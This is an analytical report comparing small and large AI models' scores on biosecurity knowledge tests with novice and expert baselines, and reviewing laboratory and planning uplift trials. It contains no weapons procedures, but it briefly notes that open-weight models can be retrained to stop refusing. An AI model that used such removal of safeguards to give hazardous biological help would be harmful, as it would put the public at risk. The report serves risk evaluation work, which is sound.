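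Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether models and students find the same questions hard, using more than 20 models and four sets of exam questions that students had taken. They asked the models to estimate how hard each question was, then compared the estimates with the students' results. The rank correlation averaged 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.13 on the medical licensing questions, the set that most resembles a hazardous-knowledge test. The researchers then used the Rasch model, a statistical method, to calculate each question's difficulty from the AI models' own right and wrong answers. These difficulties agreed with the students' even less well than the estimates had, and questions that were hard for students were often trivial for models.

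Part of this disagreement may be a ceiling effect. Strong models get most exam questions right, so there are few mistakes to show which questions are hard for them. Even if exactly the same questions were hard for models and people, the match would be difficult to detect in such data.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used far more model data, with results from more than 4,000 models on each of six tests. Difficulty ratings calculated from these results also predicted where a newer family of models would do worse, so question difficulty seems to be similar across models. But the ratings had little or no correlation with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and answer length. The correlations ranged from 0.56 on one mathematics test to −0.28 on a test of academic knowledge, both for answer length. These measures are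 weak stand-ins for human difficulty, since a question with a short answer can be very hard, and the paper did not compare the models with people's actual success rates.

Other studies find more agreement. *RIDE* (2025) sorted 2,000 mathematics questions by a human difficulty rating and calculated the average accuracy of 35 models at each level. Accuracy tended to fall as the rating rose, with a rank correlation of −0.52. In *RankLLM* (2026), twenty people judged which of two questions on the same subject was harder, and a difficulty measure based on models' answers agreed with their consensus 90% of the time. However, these judgments don't measure how often people get the questions wrong. Pairs are also easy to order when the two questions are far apart in difficulty, so 90% agreement on pairs can coexist with a lot of disagreement about the order of a whole test.

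A shared scale seems acceptable as a rough guide in mathematics but much less reliable in subjects that depend on specialist knowledge. None of these four studies tested people on hazardous-knowledge questions, so applying their results to VCT or WMDP requires some extrapolation. However, o3's results give a separate reason to doubt a shared scale for such tests. It scored above most experts on VCT but below the median expert on ProtocolQA, which could not happen if one ability governed both tests and the two groups of experts were about equally strong.

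The ability that a test measures may also differ between models and people. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, analysed a collection of safety tests with a version of item response theory that allows for more than one ability. WMDP depended strongly on general reasoning, with a loading of −0.89, where zero would mean no connection. The loading is presumably negative because a high WMDP score counts as unsafe. WMDP therefore mostly ranks models by general capability, whereas it should mostly separate people who have studied the subject from those who have not, however capable they are in other fields.

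Leaked answers would widen the gap between models and people. When a question and its answer appear in a model's training data, the question becomes easier for that model but stays just as hard for people. This is a particular concern for models trained after WMDP's questions became public in 2024.

If models and people find different questions difficult, they can get the same score with opposite strengths. Suppose a test has 50 questions that require recalling published facts and 50 that require spotting a mistake in a procedure. A small model gets 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and an expert does the reverse, so both score 50%. On a test with 80 recall questions and 20 procedure questions, the model would score 68% and the expert 32%. Neither result would mean that the model could do the expert's job, and reporting separate scores for the two kinds of question would make that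 obvious.

Exam boards compare people from two groups who have the same overall score to see whether one group does unexpectedly well on particular questions. Evaluators could do the same with models and people, but they would need far more people per question than any hazardous-knowledge test has had so far.

### Experts and models that answer different questions

Experts who answer only questions in their own specialisms usually have an advantage over a model that takes the whole test, but differences in question difficulty can favour the model instead.

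Suppose half of a test's questions are medium and half are hard, with the same difficulties as in the worked example. One expert answers only the questions in their specialism, of which a quarter are medium and the rest are hard, and scores 27%. The small model also scores 27%, but on the whole test. The two appear to be equal, although the model would have scored 16% on the expert's questions.

Expert scores are also noisy when each expert answers only a few questions. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% across 96 questions and outperformed every expert except one, who had answered two questions. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get both right a quarter of the time. A developer who used the best individual expert's score as the baseline could therefore be relying on two lucky answers.

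Refusals create the same mismatch between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT and over half of MBCT, but on the questions it did answer, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 did on the whole of each test. The questions it answered may well have been easier or less hazardous than those it refused. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what the model knows, while leaving them out means scoring it on a different set of questions. A fair comparison would use experts' results on only the questions the model answered. A user may be able to train a small open-weight model to stop refusing, so the questions it refused could be the ones that matter most.

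Item response theory can in principle compare test-takers who answered different questions, because it accounts for each question's difficulty. But enough people must answer each question to estimate its difficulty, and the same questions must be hard for both people and models. Hazardous-knowledge tests may not meet either condition.

Scoring the model on exactly the questions each expert answered is simpler and requires no new testing. This matching makes o3's lead over virologists within their own specialisms more convincing than a comparison of two overall averages. A developer who follows the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues would disclose that the experts answered different questions, but readers would need the model's score on each expert's questions to judge how much this matters.

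Outsiders could make that calculation themselves if evaluators published a table of who got which question right, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes for AI tests in general. For hazardous-knowledge tests, the table could identify questions by number and leave out the text. This would also avoid a danger that Esposito and Zhang associate with publishing the questions, that models learn the answers and the test stops measuring anything. A reader could then pick out the questions that both novices and experts attempted and see where a small model's score falls between theirs.

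## Small models' scores read against each baseline

Until evaluators publish results for each question, readers can compare a small model with people only by their overall scores. On the published figures, the same small model can score well above, level with or far below experts, depending on the test.

### Which small models beat the expert score on WMDP

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, with the 60.5% expert score on WMDP biology. All 18 scored higher, including the smallest, which has seven billion parameters.

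The table covers the open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and adds two tests on which experts did better. ProtocolQA is in its multiple-choice form. In each of BioLP-Bench's 800 cases, the model must find the error that would make a procedure fail, ignore harmless changes, and write out its answer.

| Model | Parameters | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
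| Human experts | – | 60.5% | 43.3% | 79.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 73.5% | 53.7% | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 71.6% | 53.2% | 46.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 78.6% | 61.8% | 52.8% | 12.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 79.4% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 80.7% | 59.8% | 36.1% | 8.0% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 82.2% | 69.6% | 57.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 83.4% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 18.9% |

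The testing ended in July 2025 and some of these models date from 2024, so the scores are from an earlier generation of models. Even then, the small models led the experts by 11 to 23 points in biology and by 10 to 26 in chemistry. Correcting for blind guessing widens the lead, since Llama 3.1's score falls from 71.6% to about 62% while the experts' falls from 60.5% to about 47%.

Shanghai AI Lab concluded that hazardous biological knowledge could be readily accessible across current models, which lowers barriers for attackers of every skill level. The WMDP scores support the claim about accessible knowledge much better than the claim about lower barriers. On BioLP-Bench, the best model in the table reached only 56% of the expert score, and Llama 3.1 found almost none of the errors. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored about as well as random guessing on ProtocolQA, if the questions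 have five options, as the published example does.

Whether a model beats the WMDP experts does not depend on parameter count alone. The 6.9-billion-parameter model from the *Deep Ignorance* study scored 52.8%, about eight points below the experts and about 21 points below a Qwen model of nearly the same size.

Shanghai AI Lab also proposed an early-warning threshold based on both knowledge and refusals. A model's safety score is the average of four numbers: its error rate on WMDP biology, its error rate at predicting which proteins are toxic, and its refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests. The lab set the threshold using the experts' 60.5% accuracy on WMDP, an assumed 80% accuracy on proteins, and a required 80% refusal rate on each set. This gives (39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80)/4, or about 55%, and a lower score triggers a warning.

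The two smallest models are on opposite sides of that threshold, although their WMDP scores differ by only two points. Llama 3.1 refused 100% of one set of dangerous requests and 74% of the other, which gives it a safety score of about 64%. Qwen 2.5 refused 64% and 13% of the same sets, for a safety score of about 35%. Llama 3.1's higher score is only fragile reassurance because its weights are open. If someone retrained it to stop refusing, its safety score would fall to about 20% without the model learning any biology.

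A later edition of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), does not update these comparisons. It reports tests of newer models on five other risks, including cyberattacks and self-replication, but leaves out biology and chemistry.

### Code World Model

Small models have fewer scores on the harder biology tests. Code World Model, the 32-billion-parameter programming model that Meta assessed in May 2026, is unusual in having scores on several.

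| Test | Code World Model | Random answers | Internet-only novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1% | 25% | No known score | 60.5% |
| HPCT | 31.2% | About 6% or less | 10.4% | 31% |
| VCT, text only | 23.8% | About 6% or less | 5.1% (60 questions) | 21% to 22% |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | Close to zero | No known score | 38.4% |

The model's 78.1% on WMDP biology is about three times the guessing score. This comparison shows little more than that the model knows some biology. It is also a poor basis for a release decision, because every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested scored above 70%.

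The model's lead of nearly 18 points over the experts looks more alarming. Meta puts the margin of error on the model's score at 2.3 points, so random variation in its answers cannot explain the lead. The expert baseline is the weak part of the comparison because it comes from two people answering from memory.

Code World Model's score looks unremarkable next to those of larger models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, and gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, scored 86.3%. Anyone could already download both, and Meta relied on comparisons like this when it decided to release Code World Model. Code World Model is not strong for its size either. A Qwen 3 model with eight billion parameters scored slightly higher in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, although the two evaluators used different settings.

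The most useful comparison for a release decision would be with internet-only novices on WMDP, but there seems to be no published score for them, and Zhang and colleagues did not include WMDP among their eight tests. Code World Model would score below these novices if they got 80%, and far above them if they got 50%. Either figure is plausible, because WMDP's makers say that some of the biology is easy to find in routine sources. Evaluators could measure this fairly cheaply by giving novices a random sample of 200 questions, which would keep the error from question selection to about six or seven points.

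On VCT and HPCT, which have novice scores, Code World Model got three to five times as many questions right as internet-only novices and about as many as experts. On BioLP-Bench, it got less than half the expert score.

In computer security, the human comparison is often a time instead of a score. Meta gives no human score for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but the Cybench challenges have difficulty labels based on how quickly people solved them in competition. Code World Model solved half of the easy challenges, 11% of the medium ones and 12.5% of the hard ones. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, most models solved only challenges that the fastest people had finished in under 11 minutes, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 solved one that had taken people 132 minutes. A time limit that separates novices from professionals therefore does not cleanly separate the challenges models can solve from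 those they cannot.

### Newer models and refusals

The newest figures mostly cover much larger models. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave scores for 13 open-weight models. They ranged from 48.3% to 61% on HPCT and from 43.2% to 59.3% on MBCT, the test of basic laboratory techniques. Code World Model's scores of 31.2% and 32.7% would have put it last on both tests, although the HPCT questions may have changed between the two reports.

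The number of parameters a model uses at each step can understate the hardware it needs. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters at each step, fewer than Code World Model's 32 billion, so it can generate text with relatively little computation. But running it still requires enough memory to hold all 501 billion, which makes it a large model by the standard of modest hardware.

Refusals complicate comparisons between reports. Meta found no refusals from Code World Model on the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, and gpt-oss-120b refused fewer than 2% in each subject. Beam's developer, Reflection, did not count refusals separately on VCT, HPCT or MBCT, so readers can't tell them from wrong answers.

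Refusals probably lower scores less for small models than for leading closed ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how often 52 models refused dangerous biology questions. Many that seldom refused were older or smaller, and even the open-weight model that refused most often did so on fewer than half of the questions. A low score from a small model is therefore more likely to reflect missing knowledge, but refusals are still worth checking for, since Llama 3.1 refused questions in Shanghai AI Lab's tests.

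### Nova 2.0 Lite

Nova 2.0 Lite counts as small only because Amazon sells it as a lighter model. Amazon also calls it "frontier-scale", gives no parameter count and keeps the weights private. The model scored 29% on VCT, nearly six times the internet-only novices' 5.1% and about a third more than the experts' 22.1%.

Krishna and colleagues reported the best result from three reasoning settings, so ordinary use might produce a lower score. They do not say whether the model answered the whole test or only the text questions. On the full 322 questions, the sampling error would be about five points, which is smaller than the model's seven-point lead over a fixed expert score. On about 100 text questions, it would be about nine points, so that lead could be due to chance. The model's lead over novices is larger than the sampling error in either case.

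Amazon nevertheless judged the model to be below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mostly because of how the company defines that threshold. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public tools and research and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Beating virologists on VCT is evidence that the model can give expert-level instruction, and beating internet-only novices is evidence that it offers more than public tools. Neither comparison shows that a non-expert could reliably build a weapon with the model's help.

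To judge whether the model crossed the threshold, Amazon relied on its study of nearly 800 participants. Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that ran the study, found the model below the threshold overall, despite the improvement in radiological attack planning. If the threshold had been the expert score on VCT, the same test result would have put the model above the threshold for biology.

Amazon had drawn a similar distinction for an older and larger model, which scored 30% on VCT. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that specialists graded the model's responses to 120 biology prompts. The 78 prompts it answered directly received average scores of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness, and Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold. Accurate answers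 that omit important steps would do well on a test scored only on whether each statement is true.

Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49% on ProtocolQA, and Amazon almost certainly used the multiple-choice version. The Nova Premier report labels the test as multiple choice and gives the same scores for two older models as the later report does. The 49% should therefore be compared with the 79% expert score in Shanghai AI Lab's table, which puts Nova 30 points behind. OpenAI's 42% median comes from a version with written answers, so using it as the baseline would misleadingly put Nova seven points ahead.

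### A model that scores 12% on VCT

A developer might have to decide whether to publish the weights of a small model that scores 12% on VCT and refuses no requests. Each baseline suggests a different rule for that decision, and the rules conflict.

| Comparison on VCT | How the model does | Rule the developer might follow | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, about 2% | Six times as high | Withhold a model that knows any practical virology | Withhold |
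| Internet-only novices, 5.1% | More than twice as high | Withhold a model that knows more than a novice can find online | Withhold, or first test people using it |
| Experts, about 22% | About half as high | Withhold a model that could stand in for a specialist | Release |
| Code World Model, 23.8% | About half as high | Withhold a model that beats those already available | Release |

The rule based on random answers is too strict to be useful, because it would block almost any model trained on a virology textbook. The rule based on internet-only novices fits the worry about amateurs much better, but the evidence for it is weak at this score. On the 101 text-only questions, 12% means 12 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20%. The novices' interval, at its narrowest, is about 2% to 11%. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain much of the apparent doubling.

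The gap between the model and the experts is better supported, since the experts' 22% lies outside the model's interval. But calling the model's result "half the expert score" exaggerates how far behind it is. On seven-statement questions, a score of 12% corresponds to judging about 74% of single statements correctly, compared with about 65% for the novices and 81% for the experts, so on single statements the model is slightly more than halfway from the novices to the experts.

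A model that is wrong about one statement in four could still mislead a novice badly. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect or incomplete response. A virologist could discard the bad advice and keep the rest, so the same 12% model might be more useful to a specialist than to a novice, even though the specialist needs it less.

On VCT alone, the case for releasing the model is stronger than the case against. The model scores clearly below a specialist, and its lead over novices is uncertain and was measured on questions that had passed a web-search filter. A careful developer would still want a larger novice baseline before publishing the weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

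Suppose the developer had instead tested the same model on WMDP biology and it scored 75%, which is typical of the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models in Shanghai AI Lab's table. This combination of scores is realistic, since Amazon's older Nova 1.0 Pro scored 82% on WMDP biology and 15% on VCT.

The specialist rule now leads to the opposite decision. The model's 75% beats the experts' 60.5% by more than 14 points, so a developer who withholds any model that outscores experts must withhold this one. The novice rule can't be applied without an internet-only score. Only the comparisons with random answers and with existing models lead to the same decisions as before, since 75% is far above the 25% expected from guessing and well below the larger open models' 86%.

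The developer should give the VCT result more weight. Its baseline draws on many more experts, and WMDP concentrates on theory, as AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* notes. A rule that withholds every model above 60.5% on WMDP would also have withheld all 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested, so it does little to help a developer tell a risky small model from a harmless one.

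### Whether the baseline, the test or the model causes a disagreement

When two reports disagree about a small model, readers can look for the cause by checking whether both used the same model, test and human baseline. If only the baseline differs, it explains the disagreement. Two developers can agree on every figure for the model that scores 12% on VCT and still make opposite decisions, because one worries that it could help amateurs and the other that it could substitute for specialists. More testing would not settle this; they would have to agree on which threat the decision is about.

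When a model beats experts on one test and loses to them on another, the obvious explanation is a difference between the tests, but the groups of experts usually differ too. Code World Model scores 18 points above the experts on WMDP biology and 21 points below them on BioLP-Bench. The BioLP-Bench experts could have been stronger, but that seems an unlikely explanation because they needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and practical laboratory experience.

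Comparing models only with each other gives a cleaner check. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen 3's score was 90% of OpenAI's o4-mini's on WMDP biology, but only 27% on BioLP-Bench. Small models look close to leading ones on WMDP regardless of how its human experts scored.

Models are easiest to compare when they take the same test and are measured against the same human baseline. Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite both scored about 82% on WMDP biology, but on VCT, Nova 1.0 Pro scored 15%, below the experts' 22.1%, and Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, above it. A developer who ran only WMDP would have missed this difference.

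A model's score can also change after its first test if it is run differently. Qwen 3 can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. Its eight-billion-parameter version scored 29.6% on ProtocolQA without reasoning and 52.8% with it, while its WMDP biology score rose by less than two points. An evaluator who left reasoning off would have greatly underestimated the model's ability on ProtocolQA, but only slightly on WMDP.

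Further training can have a similar effect. QwQ is a reasoning model that Alibaba built from Qwen 2.5, and both versions in the table have 32 billion parameters. QwQ scored only slightly higher than Qwen 2.5 on WMDP biology (82.2% against 80.7%) but much higher on BioLP-Bench (21.6% against 8.0%). Alibaba has far more skill and computing power than most people who download a model, so these gains are closer to an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve than to a forecast.

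Even so, it weakens the case for releasing the 12% model. If similar training multiplied that model's VCT score by the same factor of 2.7, the score would rise to about 32%, ten points above the experts. The developer's rule about specialists would then have allowed the release of a model that others could turn into one the developer would have withheld. Testing a retrained copy before release would show how much of the model's current ten-point gap below the experts is likely to last.

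## Whether outscoring people shows that a model would help them

A developer who withholds a model because it outscores specialists is assuming that people would do better work with the model's help. That assumption combines five claims:

1. The model outscores the person on the test.
2. The person can get the right answers out of the model.
3. The person can tell those answers from wrong ones.
4. The test covers the knowledge that the person lacks.
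5. Lack of knowledge holds the person back more than lack of skill, materials or time.

The first claim is no longer in doubt for the leading models. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model scored higher than every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. For small models, the claim holds on only some tests.

The other four claims depend on the user and the task, so testing the model alone cannot show whether they are true. Anthropic suggests that a capable model, unlike a website, could guide users to reliable information, provide practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, and help immediately when something goes wrong. Only trials with human participants can show whether people benefit in practice.

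### A trial in a working laboratory

The most direct test is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, who in the summer of 2025 recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they fit the "basic technical backgrounds" in AI companies' policies better than the ten people who took the written tests for Zhang and colleagues did.

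The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The team gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

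Three of the five tasks, the "core" tasks, represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but produced a harmless one. Before the trial began, the team publicly registered its main measure, the share of participants who completed all three. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Task | Model group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
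| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the model group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (P = 0.759). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

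Other measures point to a modest benefit. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more of its members succeeded. They also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The gap in cell culture success narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). With this many comparisons, one or two would probably look promising by chance.

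Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and found a probability of about 86% that AI helped at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure.

### What four completions against five can rule out

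Almost everyone expected more people to finish. The team sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues cite the survey's forecasts as 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group.

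Low completion rates reduce a trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Starting from 6.6%, doubling the odds would mean that about 12% of the model group finished, and tripling them would mean about 17%. The trial would therefore probably have missed a rise to 12%.

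With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

The trial still rules out the 15-point benefit in the forecasts and the 22-point benefit that the team had planned for, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. Forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, but they may have been right that models would roughly double the number. Their forecasts implied a ratio of 2.25 between the two completion rates, and the trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

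METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published a reflection on the result by a member of the trial team. The author reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, and argues that the trial settled an old disagreement about how well novices do without AI. That would make it easier to interpret a later trial that found a 15-point benefit.

Participants had an easier job than an attacker would, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But they could not study at home, email an expert or post a question online, and they had 156 hours in total. Someone with a year might get much further, with or without a model.

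### Wrong advice and missed advice

The benefit may have been small because participants did not use the models well. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong with an experiment. The group had only four hours of training in using AI. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

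Novices often seem to make a model's answers worse, since Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone frequently outscored the novices using them. OpenAI had assumed the opposite when it designed an earlier trial in 2024, expecting a person to improve the answers by tailoring the questions and correcting mistakes. But a score based on a single reply may understate how much a model helps someone who knows how to use it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan DNA-assembly experiments, gives the model one request and scores one reply. Its makers point out that scientists usually hold a longer conversation, in which the model can ask about available materials and revise its plan.

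The models also gave bad advice, and novices acted on it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the model group's conversations and notebooks from the molecular cloning task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill.

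Many of the 56, however, had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%, compared with 21% among all 56. A good part of the failure that looked like clumsiness was therefore bad planning, which a language model should have been especially useful for preventing.

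The 41% probably overestimates how often the others would have succeeded, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. But it gives a rough upper limit on the effect of better advice. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received good ones and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group.

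Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so the trial is better evidence about mid-2025 models than about current ones. A repeat of the trial might show a larger benefit, at least on tasks where planning is the main obstacle.

### Whether knowledge is what novices lack

A model can answer a test's questions correctly without being able to give a beginner the help they need. Hong and colleagues note that experts wrote the questions in VCT and LAB-Bench in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as predictions of how much a model would help novices. A novice who cannot tell healthy cells from dying ones needs a demonstration more than an answer to a virologist's question, which may be why both groups in the trial rated YouTube highly.

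Two tests from 2026 suggest that existing scores overstate practical knowledge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how models reason about and modify laboratory procedures, found that they were good at drawing conclusions from evidence but worse at judging which approach an expert would think best. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) warns that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that make ordinary laboratory work ambiguous.

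The last of the five claims, that knowledge matters more than skill, materials or time, is the most disputed. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons base much of their case on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

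The trial supports them on basic skills. More than half of the internet-only novices succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far fewer succeeded at virus production, though many never got to try because they had to succeed at cell culture first.

If Jia and colleagues are right, troubleshooting scores matter more than sceptics think. An attacker could learn the manual skills by practising, and the lasting obstacle would be expert judgement, which VCT is designed to test. It would then be very important to know whether a model has that judgement or only recognises the right statement when it sees one. The trial also doesn't show how much access to materials matters, because the team supplied them.

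### The OpenAI and Anthropic trials

AI companies have mostly tested whether people can write better plans with a model, which is cheaper and faster than testing people in a laboratory. The best-known early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants completed five written tasks, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each condition the trial could detect only very large effects.

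The difference between the experts' and students' gains may come from refusals rather than expertise, because the biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, which makes them a poor stand-in for novices.

Few companies followed with trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with running such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

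Anthropic has since moved to participants with more training. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no weapons expertise, wrote a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made it fail.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
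|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but no one produced a complete procedure. An average of 4.3 failures on 18 checks is a pass rate of about 76%. If the failures were independent, a procedure with that pass rate would have less than a 1% chance of passing every check. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. By the same calculation, an average of 1.8 would give about a 15% chance of a flawless procedure.

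This trial shows that a test score can greatly overstate how much a model helps people in practice. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on VCT, more than two and a half times the experts' 22.1%, yet most biologists who used it still made at least four mistakes that would each have ruined the work. The biologists also seem to have added little, since the model working alone did at least as well as the typical biologist using it.

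It is risky to draw strong conclusions about differences between models from small groups. Ten biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than ten others had done with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four or because the two groups differed in ability.

In a second exercise, Anthropic gave ten biologists access to Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that had both benefited a lot from the model and was likely to succeed. The exercise had no internet-only group, so the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed rather than measure it.

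Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several specialists independently concluded that it helped most in the areas the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that they might have this impression partly because people miss errors outside their own field. The model also presented speculation as confidently as established facts, which makes errors harder to spot even for trained people.

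By June 2026, however, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still placed it below the company's threshold for novel weapons.

Safety reports still often compare models' scores with those of experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench with the 36.4% scored by the 80th-percentile expert, and notes that the test may soon be too easy to be useful. Companies probably rely on such tests more because trials are slow than because they are expensive. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models in that time. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for developing VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

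### Whether to measure novices or trained people

People who favour testing novices point out that novices vastly outnumber specialists. If willingness to commit mass murder is extremely rare, almost everyone who has it will lack a doctorate in biology, and a model that made such people capable of it would add far more danger than one that helped a few specialists work faster.

Others think that models will help trained people sooner than novices, and that this help matters more. A biologist knows what to ask and can discard bad answers, so a model will be useful to biologists well before it can guide a beginner. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will notice the danger too late. This argument has some historical support, since trained scientists worked on the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

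*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives estimates that help compare the two positions. The estimates cover lone attackers and very small groups, before and after AI becomes good enough to coach people through laboratory work and attack planning.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus in a laboratory | Of those able, how many would try in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
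| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3 per million |
| People with science or technology degrees | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03 per million, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01 per million, rising to 0.02 |

Multiplying across each row gives the expected number of attempts a year by capable people. Before AI coaching, biologists with doctorates account for about half of the total, although they are less than 0.1% of the population considered. With coaching, they account for about a tenth, and people with science or technology degrees account for most of the rest. The total would rise by about half if AI helped only the biologists, but roughly elevenfold if it helped everyone as much as the table assumes.

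Both sides could therefore be right about different stages. Trained people are the better group to watch while models help only those who can check the answers, and less trained people become more important once models can coach them reliably. These are one person's estimates about extremely rare events, and small changes to the last column would change the relative importance of the two groups. The estimates also assume that every successful attack is equally harmful, which may understate the danger from experts.

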